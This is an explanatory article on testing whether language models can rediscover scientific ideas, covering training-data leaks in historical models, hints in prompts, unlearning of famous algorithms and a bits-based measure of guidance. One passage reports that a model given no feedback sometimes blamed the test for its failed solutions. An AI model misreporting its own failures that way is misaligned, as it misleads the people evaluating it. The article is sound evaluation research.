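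The evaluation problems present evidence for the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay. The model has to work out why the physics it learned fails to explain the evidence. Version 6 has a physics score of 0.58, and version 11 is the best according to the notes. The notes don't include the score's scale or who judged it, so the score may help rank Hla's versions but cannot show how close any of them came to quantum theory.

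The prompts also give away much of the discovery, part of which was choosing the right observation and concluding that the existing theory was at fault. Physicists in 1900 had plenty of unexplained observations, and it was hard to tell which ones needed new physics. Many turned out not to. Zahavy recounts that astronomers attributed a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which general relativity later explained, to an unseen planet called Vulcan.

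Suppose GPT-1900 would have picked out the photoelectric effect by itself in one attempt out of 64, and would then have concluded that the theory was at fault in one of 16. Naming the observation in the prompt supplies six bits, and stating that the old physics fails supplies four more. Together these make the model about a thousand times as likely to start in the right place. A good answer from that starting point shows that the model can complete an idea, which is still worth knowing about such a small model.

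Reinforcement learning could have given the model more hints. If the judge that awarded the rewards knew the modern explanation, each reward signalled that the model was getting closer to it, much like the ecologist's "not quite" repeated throughout a training run. Hla also chose the point in training at which version 6 scored highest on the evaluation, which inflates the score for the same reason that ending a conversation at the right answer does.

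The dates of the training texts also matter. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard GPT-1900 base includes some text from after 1900 and describes a cleaner version that Hla trained without it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which Hla describes as the foundation for the physics reasoning models, was trained further on pre-1905 physics texts. Max Planck introduced quanta of energy to explain the radiation of hot bodies at the end of 1900, so those texts could contain the idea that one of the evaluation's topics leads to. Hla deliberately gave a sibling model, *GPT-1905*, the later cutoff. Its training texts cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory, the source of much of the mathematics of special relativity, which can leave the model much less to discover.

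### Detecting text from after the cutoff

A book can contain text written long after the date on its title page. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains how later text can get into the training data of a model like Talkie. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained this 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, a library catalogue may give the wrong year, and editors may add footnotes decades later. The developers used a program to filter out such text, but information about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations still got through.

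Even so, when asked directly about a second world war, Talkie answered that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A model may fail to use something from its training data in one answer and then use it in the next. Its failure to mention the target idea in conversation is therefore poor evidence that the idea was absent from its training data.

Luo and colleagues ran more systematic checks on several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text written between 1700 and 1913. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and calculated the surprise of each description under each model, in bits, using the same −log₂ p formula that gives the size of a hint. They divided the result by the length of the text so that long descriptions did not count for more. For the historical models,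 surprise was higher for events after the cutoff than for earlier ones. For a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was about the same throughout, so the rise does not come simply from later events being harder to describe.

They also asked the models whether they knew about an event and when it happened. A correct answer counts as knowledge if the event came before the cutoff and as a leak if it came after. This kind of question has revealed a leak in Talkie, which correctly named the American president in 1936.

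Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a historical model to hold a conversation, because examples of good answers normally come from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers from words in the historical source passages, allowing only a short list of extra words such as "the" and "this". Talkie's developers took examples from old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning.

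These checks reveal more about the training data as a whole than about any single book in it. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) built a classical Chinese model whose training data was supposed to stop at 1840. The first attempt dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection mostly ended at 1644 but had twentieth-century writing scattered through it.

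Liu dated the books again, cleaned them, and searched for later text using signs that the cleaning rules had not used. The search found at least four books that appeared to date from after 1840, and a medical classic that still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The surprise test still looked reassuring. Measured against a modern model, Lüshi-1840's surprise was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820, while other modern models showed almost no difference. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the known late material.

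A single leaked page that states the target idea is enough to spoil the test. An evaluator who uses a historical model should therefore search its training text for that specific idea and for the names, terms and formulas that people later attached to it.

### Asking a modern model to pretend

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1911 is far cheaper than training a new one. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question.

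A model told to forget relativity can avoid mentioning it, but what it learned may still affect which old experiments it brings up, which explanations it drops and when it stops looking. A physicist playing a colleague from 1911 would have the same problem, because she could avoid every modern term and still know which of her ideas would fail. The instruction can also reveal the answer, as in "Forget general relativity, then explain Mercury's orbit."

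Unlearning is further training meant to stop a model from recalling a chosen piece of knowledge. It changes the model itself, which an instruction does not, and researchers have tried it on well-known algorithms. The evaluator still has to show that the model has lost the idea and hasn't just stopped naming it. Textbooks build on important ideas for hundreds of pages, so a model may be able to reconstruct a missing idea from everything else it has read.

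### Hiding a known idea

An evaluator can try to stop the model from recognising the problem without changing what the model knows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much difference this makes. The researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters five scientific episodes, three historical and two constructed for the experiment. In each, the model had to say which of two competing accounts reinterpreted the existing theory. In one episode, the two accounts were relativity and Lorentz's aether theory.

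The model was right 87 percent of the time when the episodes kept their names. When the researchers replaced every identifier with a meaningless one, it was right 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Leaving out the statistics on how well each account fitted the data made little difference, with 53 percent correct. Each figure comes from 60 trials. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time in every condition, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable even when the identifiers around it are renamed.

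The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging it. That fits the episode about quasicrystals, where accuracy fell from 100 to 50 percent. But accuracy also fell on the constructed episodes, from 83 to 25 percent, and the model presumably had no history of those to recall. Names seem to have helped the model understand the problems as well as recognise them. An evaluator who disguises a famous problem should disguise an obscure one of similar difficulty in the same way, and measure how much more the score drops on the famous one.

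Replacing names is the mildest way to disguise a known idea. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's terminology. This makes the discoveries harder for a model to recognize, but whoever writes such a puzzle knows the solution and has to decide which details to keep. If the writer keeps only the details the solution needs, part of the solving has already been done for the model.

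In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tested whether ChatGPT Pro could discover that planets move in ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did from Tycho Brahe's observations, without knowing that the data concerned planets. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star, using orbits slightly different from the real ones so that ChatGPT could not recognize them from a familiar number. Then he removed the labels and told ChatGPT that the roughly 15,000 observations came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. He also deliberately hinted that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical, which he justified by a similar bias in Kepler's time.

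ChatGPT Pro worked for 67 minutes. It tried circles, added more to improve the fit, and arrived at a sum of two circular motions, which amounts to both planets circling the sun. It did not discover that their orbits were ellipses. Panchekha then told it that the answer involved two ellipses and a spherical transformation, and after another 41 minutes it replied that the data supported this well.

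That agreement shows recognition at most, and Panchekha did not test whether the model would also accept a false answer. The failure is harder to interpret because Kepler knew he was watching planets from another planet, whereas the model was looking for a circuit. Panchekha suspected that hiding the fact that the measurements were spherical might have made the task too hard. A disguise can remove information that the original discoverer had, so the evaluator should compare what the model was told with what the discoverer knew before interpreting a failure.

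### A checklist for choosing a target

1. Write down the target idea before the test and leave a dated copy with someone who is not involved.
2. Look for the earliest trace of the idea in talks, abstracts, drafts and uploads. Compare that date with the end of all the model's training, including any later tuning.
3. If the training text is available, search it for the idea in several wordings. Include terms that the people who cleaned the text did not use.
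4. In separate conversations, with any memory between them switched off, ask the model about the idea by name, by description and by author. A correct answer rules the target out, but a wrong one does not prove that the model has never met it.
5. If the model's probabilities are available, compare its surprise at the target with its surprise at a plausible false rival. Repeat this with an older model that cannot have read the idea, because a true idea may be less surprising simply because it makes more sense.
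6. If the idea is in disguise, ask a fresh copy of the model what the problem reminds it of. If it names the original, the disguise has failed.
7. Ask an expert whether the idea is correct and whether someone could reach it from the information the model will have.

### A clean model or a capable one

The models least likely to know a famous discovery are also poor at science. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC, a set of school science questions divided into an easier and a harder part. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right.

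| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions' modern language puts the older models at a disadvantage, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. These models also have much less text to learn from, and most of it comes from scans. The Decoder reports that in experiments by Talkie's developers, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30 percent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, noted the model's open release in April. In their announcement, *Introducing talkie*, the developers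 were already planning a successor at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

If a model does no better than guessing on the harder school questions, we can learn almost nothing about what language models can do from its failure to find general relativity. A success would be so surprising that the obvious response would be to search its training text for a leak. A leading modern model, by contrast, can already recite general relativity, so a success would be no evidence that it can generate the idea independently. But a failure on a fairly disguised discovery would count against it, because it had every advantage.

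To test whether the best current models can generate ideas independently, an evaluator therefore has to use recent papers or unpublished work. A model has probably never read these, but the evaluator cannot be certain how good the target idea is.

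## Deciding what the prompt may contain

An evaluator who has found a suitable target still has to describe the task to the model, and the description can give away as much as a string of leading questions. The ecologist could choose any of these prompts for her idea, which reveal more and more of it:

| What the prompt contains | For the songbird |
|---|---|
| A field | "Propose a research idea about birds in towns." |
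| A problem | "Why is this songbird disappearing from towns?" |
| A bibliography | The forty papers that the ecologist's draft cites |
| The two parent papers | One paper on street lighting and insects, and one on chicks that hatch after their food has gone |
| A conceptual hint | "Consider what could shift the timing of the chicks' food." |
| A step-by-step description | "Light at night brings the insects out early. Compare the date they run out with the date the chicks hatch, and explain the decline." |

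The order is only approximate, because three well-chosen papers may reveal more than a vague conceptual hint. With the last prompt, the model only has to develop the idea. The first two prompts, and perhaps the third, can test whether the model reaches the idea on its own, but only if the ecologist did not use her idea to write them.

### Choosing the problem

If the prompt names only a field, the model has to find the problem as well as the answer. Very few attempts would arrive at this bird's decline, so evaluators nearly always state the problem. But a model that explains the decline when asked has not shown that it would have noticed it or thought it worth explaining.

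The prompt may pose the problem if the evaluator discloses this, since scientists often work on problems that other people have posed. It is worse when the answer has shaped the wording. Suppose an ecologist thinks a songbird is declining in towns because street lighting leaves its chicks short of food. Asking "Why are this songbird's chicks starving in towns?" may seem to her the same as asking why the bird is declining, but it rules out cats as the cause, and she might never have mentioned the chicks without her idea. The prompts for GPT-1900 had a similar fault, because they told the model that the old physics had failed. A condition on the answer can reveal just as much. If the ecologist asks for a cause that a town council could remove overnight, she nearly gives away the answer.

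The best way to avoid leading the model to the idea is to copy the problem from something written before anyone had the idea. For an idea about a bird's decline, the source could be the survey that first reported the decline.

### What a bibliography gives away

A paper's reference list can reveal its idea, even though the list contains only other people's work. Researchers usually finish the list after they have the idea, and they choose references that bear on it. If eight of the ecologist's forty references are about street lighting, including the list in the prompt could lead the model to light even if nothing else in the prompt mentions it.

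In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could work out a paper's idea from its bibliography. They used 643 recent papers from the talks at a machine-learning conference and from five Nature journals covering astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. Each of seven leading models read the titles and abstracts of a paper's references and proposed five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis described the same core idea as the real paper's title and abstract.

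To prevent prompt leakage, the researchers removed every reference that was undated or came out on or after the paper's publication date. They also replaced the details of each reference with a label such as "ref-001" so that journal names couldn't identify the paper. The models could not search the web, and no model judged its own hypotheses.

Between 3.4 and 15.0 percent of the hypotheses matched, depending on the model and the field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, at 13.3 percent. The rate is higher when counted by paper, with the best single model in each field having at least one match among its five hypotheses for about 55 percent of papers.

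The bibliographies probably account for much of this remarkable result. The study's own instructions suggest this. In a second experiment, four models reviewed one another's hypotheses and voted on them in a tournament, with instructions to prefer the hypothesis that better fitted the research idea *implied* by the bibliography. Hiding the journal names doesn't remove this kind of hint.

The study uses the single models as its baseline for the tournament, which raised the average match rate to 36.0 percent. But the tournament kept five of twenty hypotheses, and the share of papers with at least one match rose only from 55 to 57 percent. The study doesn't include the baseline an evaluator would need to measure how much the bibliographies revealed, such as the same models working from the references of another paper in the same field.

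The precautions also can't prevent training contamination, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples of a clear match, the target paper measured how much language models memorise by training them on random data, and the model Kimi K3 proposed almost exactly that. But the paper had been public since May 2025, and the researchers estimate that Kimi K3's training data runs to March 2026, so that data may have included the paper.

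Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the matches. About 12 percent of the best single models' hypotheses still matched on the 236 papers that first appeared after that March date, compared with 15 percent across all the papers.

### Handing over the two parent papers

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil could treat Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another linked the syndrome to viscous blood. Anyone who reads both can draw the conclusion, so Swanson's achievement was largely to bring them together. A test that includes a paper from each group in the prompt does this step for the model.

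In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from about 17,000 papers. A Gemini model read each finished paper, picked two earlier papers whose ideas it combined, and explained what the combination had made possible. Another model removed the explanation's references to the finished paper, and the result became the target. The model being tested had to produce this target from summaries of the two earlier papers alone.

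So the pair came from a system that had read the answer. A thousand relevant papers contain about 500,000 possible pairs, and if all of them were equally likely, identifying the right one would supply nearly 19 bits of information. He-Yueya and colleagues say they assume an ideal choice of parent papers in order to study only what a model does with them.

Even with this much help, the models did not do especially well. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the target, with 5 or 6 meaning a partial overlap that missed at least one central mechanism. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.43, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning to predict such targets, using only papers about language. The trained model averaged 5.97 and also improved in fields as distant as biology and economics. A small model can therefore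 learn to combine two given papers, but the scores don't measure whether it could have chosen the papers itself.

Some of the low scores may also come from the targets. The instructions for picking the parents allowed the combination to be a technique or design choice rather than the paper's main idea, so a model that guessed the main idea could lose points for missing a detail.

The bibliography test and the parent-paper test used different papers, models and scores, so comparing their results does not show how much each kind of help improves performance. To measure that, an evaluator has to give the same models the same targets with different amounts of help.

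### Twenty algorithms at three hint levels

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 20 famous algorithms, or procedures for solving computing problems. The 20 included Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest routes through a network and Strassen's method for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

Every modern model has met these algorithms many times, so the researchers first used unlearning. For each algorithm, they trained a separate copy of each of three open models to stop recalling it. The training had two stages:

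1. They replaced the algorithm's name with a random string and asked the model about it. The model naturally didn't recognise the string. They then put the real name back and trained the model on its own puzzled answers.
2. They asked the model questions about the algorithm and the problems it solves. A judge, itself a language model, rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The researchers began each answer for the model with words claiming that it remembered, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning to open with a refusal.

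During the second stage, the model also practised ordinary mathematics and programming to preserve its other abilities. Afterwards the researchers questioned each copy about its missing algorithm. On average, the judge found no sign of the knowledge in 96 percent of answers from one model, 94 percent from another and 90 percent from the third.

Each copy then received a programming problem that its missing algorithm solves. It could run Python code and had up to 20 rounds. When a solution failed, the same unlearned model, acting as a verifier, explained what was wrong without giving the correct solution. A solution counted if it passed a set of tests within a time limit, and the researchers read every accepted solution to exclude any that had passed by luck.

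Each algorithm had 128 trials at each of three hint levels, spread over eight versions of the problem. The first level's prompt contained only the task. The second added a conceptual hint, and the third described the algorithm step by step in ordinary language. The percentages below are averages over the 20 algorithms.

| Unlearned model | No hint | Conceptual hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
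| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without a hint, all three models failed every time on the same nine of the 20 algorithms. With the step-by-step description, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered all 20 at least once. On their own, the results with the description could mislead a reader into thinking that a small model can reinvent the foundations of computer science unaided.

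"Never" here means never in 128 trials per model. A model with a 1% chance of success on each trial would still fail all 128 more than a quarter of the time.

The hints also differed in how much they revealed, which the averages don't show. The conceptual hint for Dijkstra's algorithm gave very nearly the whole algorithm: pick the unvisited point that seems closest to the start, use it to update the distances to its neighbours, and repeat. The hint for Strassen's algorithm suggested dividing the matrices into quarters and using fewer than eight multiplications, which describes the goal but not how to reach it. With the hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate rose from 56 to 70 percent on Dijkstra's algorithm but stayed at zero on Strassen's. A label such as "conceptual hint" is therefore a poor guide to how much a prompt reveals.

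### The hint in the "no hint" prompt

The prompt without hints still specified how efficient the algorithm the model invented had to be. For Dijkstra's problem, the running time could grow no faster than the square of the number of points in the network. This requirement rules out several well-known methods, and a model can also reason backwards from it.

Stating the required running time in the prompt evidently gave the model a hint. In one successful trial, a Qwen model that had been made to unlearn Dijkstra's algorithm first tried a method that was too slow. It then reasoned that it could meet the required time by scanning all the unprocessed points after each step and choosing the nearest, which is the algorithm's central step. Given the same problem, the original model inferred from the required time that the answer was probably Dijkstra's algorithm, and worked out which version.

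The requirement for Strassen's algorithm revealed even more. One can multiply two n-by-n matrices by cutting each into quarters and multiplying the quarters, which ordinarily takes eight smaller multiplications. Each of those takes eight smaller ones, and so on until only single numbers are left. The matrices can be halved log₂ n times, so the total is 8^(log₂ n), or n³. With seven multiplications instead of eight, the total is 7^(log₂ n), or n^(log₂ 7), which is about n^2.81.

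The prompt asked for a running time of n^(log₂ 7). Anyone who knows how such methods work can infer from this that the solution uses seven multiplications, which is more precise than the conceptual hint of "fewer than eight". Before Strassen published his method in 1969, a person would have had no reason to ask for this running time, since much of his discovery was that any method could be faster than n³.

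The unlearned models still failed to find Strassen's algorithm, so this hint did not inflate their scores there. But for the eleven algorithms that a model did recover, the "no hint" figures show what it can do when told how good the answer has to be. Zhao and colleagues could have measured the hint's effect by asking only for the fastest method the model could find.

### How to read the failures

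The researchers treat the unhinted rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning is incomplete and any knowledge that survives can only help. Some clearly did survive, since the judge concluded that 28 percent of the answers from the copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking that was supposed to have forgotten Dijkstra's algorithm still revealed knowledge of it.

But unlearning can also make a model worse at inventing. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge was instructed to withhold the reward if the answer correctly stated the central step, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. One training question was how to find the shortest path when no distance is negative, which is almost the same as the test problem. So the training may have taught the models to avoid the derivation that the test later required.

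The researchers reply to a version of this worry. They kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data, and the models readily wrote the algorithms when given a description. This shows that the models weren't refusing everything to do with the subject, but following a description is different from proposing the idea, so they may still have been less free to think of it than before.

Unlearning also did some general damage. Gemma-4-12B's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 68 percent. The copy that had unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning tasks at the lowest cost, scored 53 percent.

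For some algorithms, the hard part was writing the program. Even when the prompt described every step, the models recovered Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once, in only 5 to 19 percent of trials. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking never produced Strassen's algorithm without a step-by-step description, so its failure after unlearning isn't evidence that it needed to remember the idea.

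All three unlearned models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply to larger ones. They included two models of about 30 billion parameters in a milder experiment, which left the knowledge in place but blocked the models from writing the names of algorithms. Across four models, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points. Part of this drop may be a side effect, because the block also covered some pieces of ordinary words, and scores on general tests fell slightly. Still, a name seems to help a model retrieve related knowledge, which is a good reason to keep names out of prompts.

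Telling the models why their solutions had failed made them succeed in more trials but didn't increase the number of different algorithms they recovered. Without feedback, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered the algorithms in 20.5 percent of trials. Explanations from its own unlearned copy raised this to 30.1 percent, and explanations from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to 36.6 percent. It recovered ten of the 20 algorithms in all three conditions.

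Without feedback, the model tended to write less each round and sometimes attributed its failures to the test. The explanations kept it working. They were apparently enough to get a model to an idea it was already capable of reaching, but they didn't expand the range of ideas it could reach.

### A research task with and without hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) applied a similar design to a problem from current AI research instead of textbook algorithms. Enthusiasts compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and they publish the code for each new record. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an AI agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next.

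The agent works either without hints or with a hint that describes what the next record holder changed. The hint can be an outline of the code, an explanation in words or something like a short research paper. The agents recovered less than a fifth of the improvement on average without hints, and even the best recovered less than half with them.

Anyone could pose the problem "Make this program train faster" without knowing the answer, so the unhinted condition reveals less than a request for a particular efficiency would. But the score depends only on speed, so an agent could do well with a different idea from the record holder's, or find the same idea and score poorly because it implemented it badly. The benchmark measures whether hints help an agent make progress, but only indirectly measures whether the agent can generate the record holder's idea independently.

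These scores are also a poor guide to today's models, because the agents used models from early 2025 or before, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and later models are far more capable. Anyone repeating the test would have to use records set after each model's knowledge cutoff, because the records and their explanations are public.

Some researchers have stopped giving such agents a known record to match. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, which has AI agents run their own research on training a small language model with a single graphics processor. The user can't lead an agent to an improvement that nobody has found, but can still suggest promising directions, so the instructions need as much scrutiny as any other prompt.

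### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

The dispute over Google's co-scientist is about what José Penadés's team at Imperial College London put into the prompt. The team studies pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move from one bacterium to another by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that carries its DNA and a tail that attaches to the next bacterium. A cf-PICI can build its own head but not a tail.

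Phage tails usually fit only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in quite different species. The team spent years finding out how. The heads leave the cell without tails and then pick up tails from various phages, including those that infect other species. These tails let the cf-PICIs enter new kinds of bacteria.

Before publishing this, the team gave the co-scientist about a page of background, the question of how cf-PICIs come to be in so many species, and some earlier research. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that the heads interact with the tails of a wide range of phages. Penadés told the BBC in February 2025 that he was so startled he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not, and the case looked like an independent rediscovery.

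The team had supplied its own 2023 paper as related work. The paper's title described a family of these elements that "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". *New Scientist* pointed this out in March 2025 and argued that the team had given the system everything it needed. A reader of the 2023 paper already knows that cf-PICIs travel on stolen tails and that tails determine which bacteria they can enter. To explain how cf-PICIs reach new species, that reader only has to suggest that they steal tails from more kinds of phages.

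Penadés accepted much of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told the magazine, and he credited the system with putting the bits together. It does deserve some credit, because his own team knew the same papers and missed the answer. They had assumed that a cf-PICI could only take tails from phages in the same cell. The system either rejected that assumption or never used it, and its output would look the same in both cases.

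Supplying the 2023 paper may also have been fair, since anyone who wanted to know how cf-PICIs spread would read it, even without knowing the answer. But people who knew the answer wrote the page and chose its few papers from a large literature. They may have chosen the same papers as a colleague who didn't know the answer, but the result can't show whether they did.

The case is good evidence that, given well-chosen material, the system could take a short, useful step that experts had missed, but weak evidence that it would have reached the idea from the question alone. The team later compared the co-scientist with other language models, which can show whether it is better at this step but not how much of the idea was already on the page. We would have learned more if the team had run the question without the 2023 paper, and again with a page written by a microbiologist who had not heard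 the result.

Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa also co-authored Google's paper on the system. That is no reason to doubt their account, but it would have been better if someone else had written the prompt.

### Finding leaked answers automatically

An evaluator with hundreds of prompts can't discuss each one like this and may want a program to search them for leaks. Researchers who build teaching software have a similar problem, since a good hint should help a student without stating the answer.

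Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, had 18 open models write series of hints for school-level science questions. They scored the hints automatically on five qualities, including how informative they were and whether they leaked the answer. Improving the hints on either of these two qualities tended to make them worse on the other. An evaluator should expect the same trade-off in prompts, so the more a piece of background helps, the more reason there is to check whether it helps by giving away the target.

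In one of their examples, a learner had to say what kind of organism *Candida* and *Trichophyton* are, and guessed worms and then bacteria. The next hint connected the two organisms with athlete's foot and thrush, and the learner answered "fungus". A simple search for the word "fungus" would miss that hint, though it gives the answer to anyone who knows what causes athlete's foot.

The answers in that study averaged about one and a half words, and a research idea is much harder to search for because people can express it in many ways. Automatic scores also agreed only partly with what the study's 41 participants found helpful. A program can catch crude leaks, such as the ecologist's file called "streetlight_draft", but a prompt that passes may still contain many hints.

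A more reliable check is to see what people or models guess from the prompt. The ecologist can show it to several colleagues who don't know her idea and ask what answer they think its author has in mind. She should show other colleagues the plain question from the bird survey, because street lighting may simply be an obvious answer to ornithologists. The result counts against her prompt only if the first group names street lighting more often than the second. She can make the same comparison with an older language model, which takes less effort and lets her remove one sentence at a time to find the one that gives the idea away.

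### A protocol for fixed prompts

The ecologist should finalize every prompt, including the instructions, uploaded papers and file names, and set the number of attempts before she sees any answers from the model under test. She can leave a dated copy of all this with whoever holds her sealed idea.

Evaluators easily break this rule without noticing, because rewriting a prompt feels like fixing a mistake. Suppose the model fails ten times, and after each failure the ecologist makes the question a little clearer. If the eleventh version works, she has led the model to the idea over eleven conversations, even though each contains only one question that doesn't seem leading. If a prompt is faulty, she should correct it, discard the earlier results and say that she did so. Trying the wording on an unrelated problem first is a better way to find such faults.

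Someone who doesn't know the target should write the unhinted prompt. The ecologist can give a colleague the published survey and ask him to turn it into a question for the model. If the model gets background reading, he should choose it by a rule that doesn't depend on the answer, such as every paper from the past ten years that mentions the bird. If only the ecologist has the expertise to write the prompt, a colleague who doesn't know the idea should at least check it and ask her to justify each detail with a reason other than that it turns out to matter.

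Only somebody who knows the idea can write the prompts with hints. She might prepare one that adds her bibliography, one that adds a conceptual hint and one that describes the idea step by step. Each should add its hint to the full unhinted prompt, so that any difference in the results comes from the hint.

Every attempt needs a fresh conversation, because adding a hint after a failure also reveals to the model that its last answer was wrong. The ecologist should also run the same number of attempts at each level. Otherwise a level may look better only because the model had more chances.

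The step-by-step level is worth running even though success there would not show originality. If the model can't state the idea clearly after reading a full description of it, its failures at the other levels may come from poor writing, missing background or an overly strict judge, so they aren't evidence that it lacks originality.

The ecologist should report the result without hints first, with the full text of the prompt and the number of attempts. She might write that the model gave her explanation in none of 200 attempts with the question alone, 6 of 200 with the bibliography, 90 of 200 with the conceptual hint and 198 of 200 with the steps. Readers can then see that the model can follow the steps to the idea and often complete it from a hint, but has not yet reached it from the question alone. If she gave the conceptual-hint result first, most readers would remember that the model had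 worked out why the bird was disappearing.

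## Measuring guidance in bits

The ecologist's report doesn't show how likely the model is to reach her idea without help, or how much of the idea the conceptual hint gave away. After 200 failures without a hint, the chance is probably below 1.5 percent, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Priced Guidance, the method of Wen and colleagues, addresses both problems. Someone who knows the target idea may lead the model all the way to it, but every piece of help is measured in bits. The total gives a lower bound on the model's chance of reaching the idea without help.

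### The protocol

Wen and colleagues call the model under test the *generator*. A second model, the *guide*, has read a summary of the target idea. A run has four steps:

1. Without seeing the target, the generator thinks about what the idea might be. It then writes a multiple-choice question and gives each answer a probability above zero, so that the probabilities add up to one.
2. The guide picks one of the answers. If the generator gave that answer probability p, the pick costs −log₂ p bits.
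3. The generator reads the pick, thinks further, and either asks another question or submits a final idea.
4. A judge decides whether the final idea matches the target. If the judge would accept the idea with probability q, this adds −log₂ q bits. An idea that the judge always accepts adds nothing, and one that it accepts half the time adds one bit.

The sum of these costs is K, the *compression cost* of the run.

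The guide can only pick from the generator's list, so to reject the whole list it has to pick an answer such as "none of these", which has its own probability and therefore its own number of bits. If the guide can decide when the generator submits, "submit" also has to be an answer whose bits are counted. The guide can be as capable as desired, and can even consult the judge in private, because the generator gets no help from reasoning it never sees.

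The paper's example is ResNet, a design for neural networks in which each block of layers learns only a correction to its input, while a shortcut carries the input past the block unchanged. The generator's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it assigns a probability of 0.45 to language processing, 0.25 to robotics and 0.30 to computer vision. The guide's answer is computer vision, which adds 1.74 bits. Two more answers bring the total to 7.38 bits, and the generator then submits the right idea, which the judge accepts. Together the three answers had a probability of 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 167. The questions and probabilities are invented, and real runs require far more bits.

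### Why the cost bounds the chance of success

The same generator can also run without a guide. In an *unguided* run, a random draw picks each answer using the probabilities that the generator has just written down. Nothing else changes. The theorem states that

P(unguided success) ≥ E[2^−K],

where E means the average over guided runs. The proof takes five steps:

1. A language model chooses its words partly at random. Imagine writing down all these random choices on a tape before the run starts. With the tape fixed, the generator always responds to the same answers in the same way, so the answers alone determine what happens.
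2. Take a guided run in which the picked answers had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. An unguided run with the same tape picks the same first answer with probability p₁. The generator then asks the same second question, and the draw picks the same answer to that with probability p₂. The chance of matching every pick is the product of these probabilities, which is 2^−C if the picks cost C bits in total.
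3. An unguided run that matches every pick ends with the same final idea, and the judge accepts it with probability q. The chance of succeeding in this way is therefore q × 2^−C, which equals 2^−K.
4. Other sequences of answers may also lead to success, and they can only add to the chance. With this tape, an unguided run therefore succeeds with probability at least 2^−K.
5. The tape does not depend on the target, so guided and unguided runs draw their tapes in the same way. Averaging over all the tapes and all the guide's choices gives the theorem.

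The proof holds for any guide, good or bad. A poor guide leads the generator along a path that takes more bits than necessary, or fails to get it to the answer, and the bound is then lower than it could have been but still true. The proof also holds if the generator's probabilities aren't sensible. If the generator gives the right answer too small a chance, guiding it there takes more bits, and the unguided run has the same small chance of drawing that answer.

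This also limits the bound to a generator that asks itself questions and chooses the answers at random. A chatbot that simply answers "Why is this songbird disappearing from towns?" could have a higher or lower chance of success.

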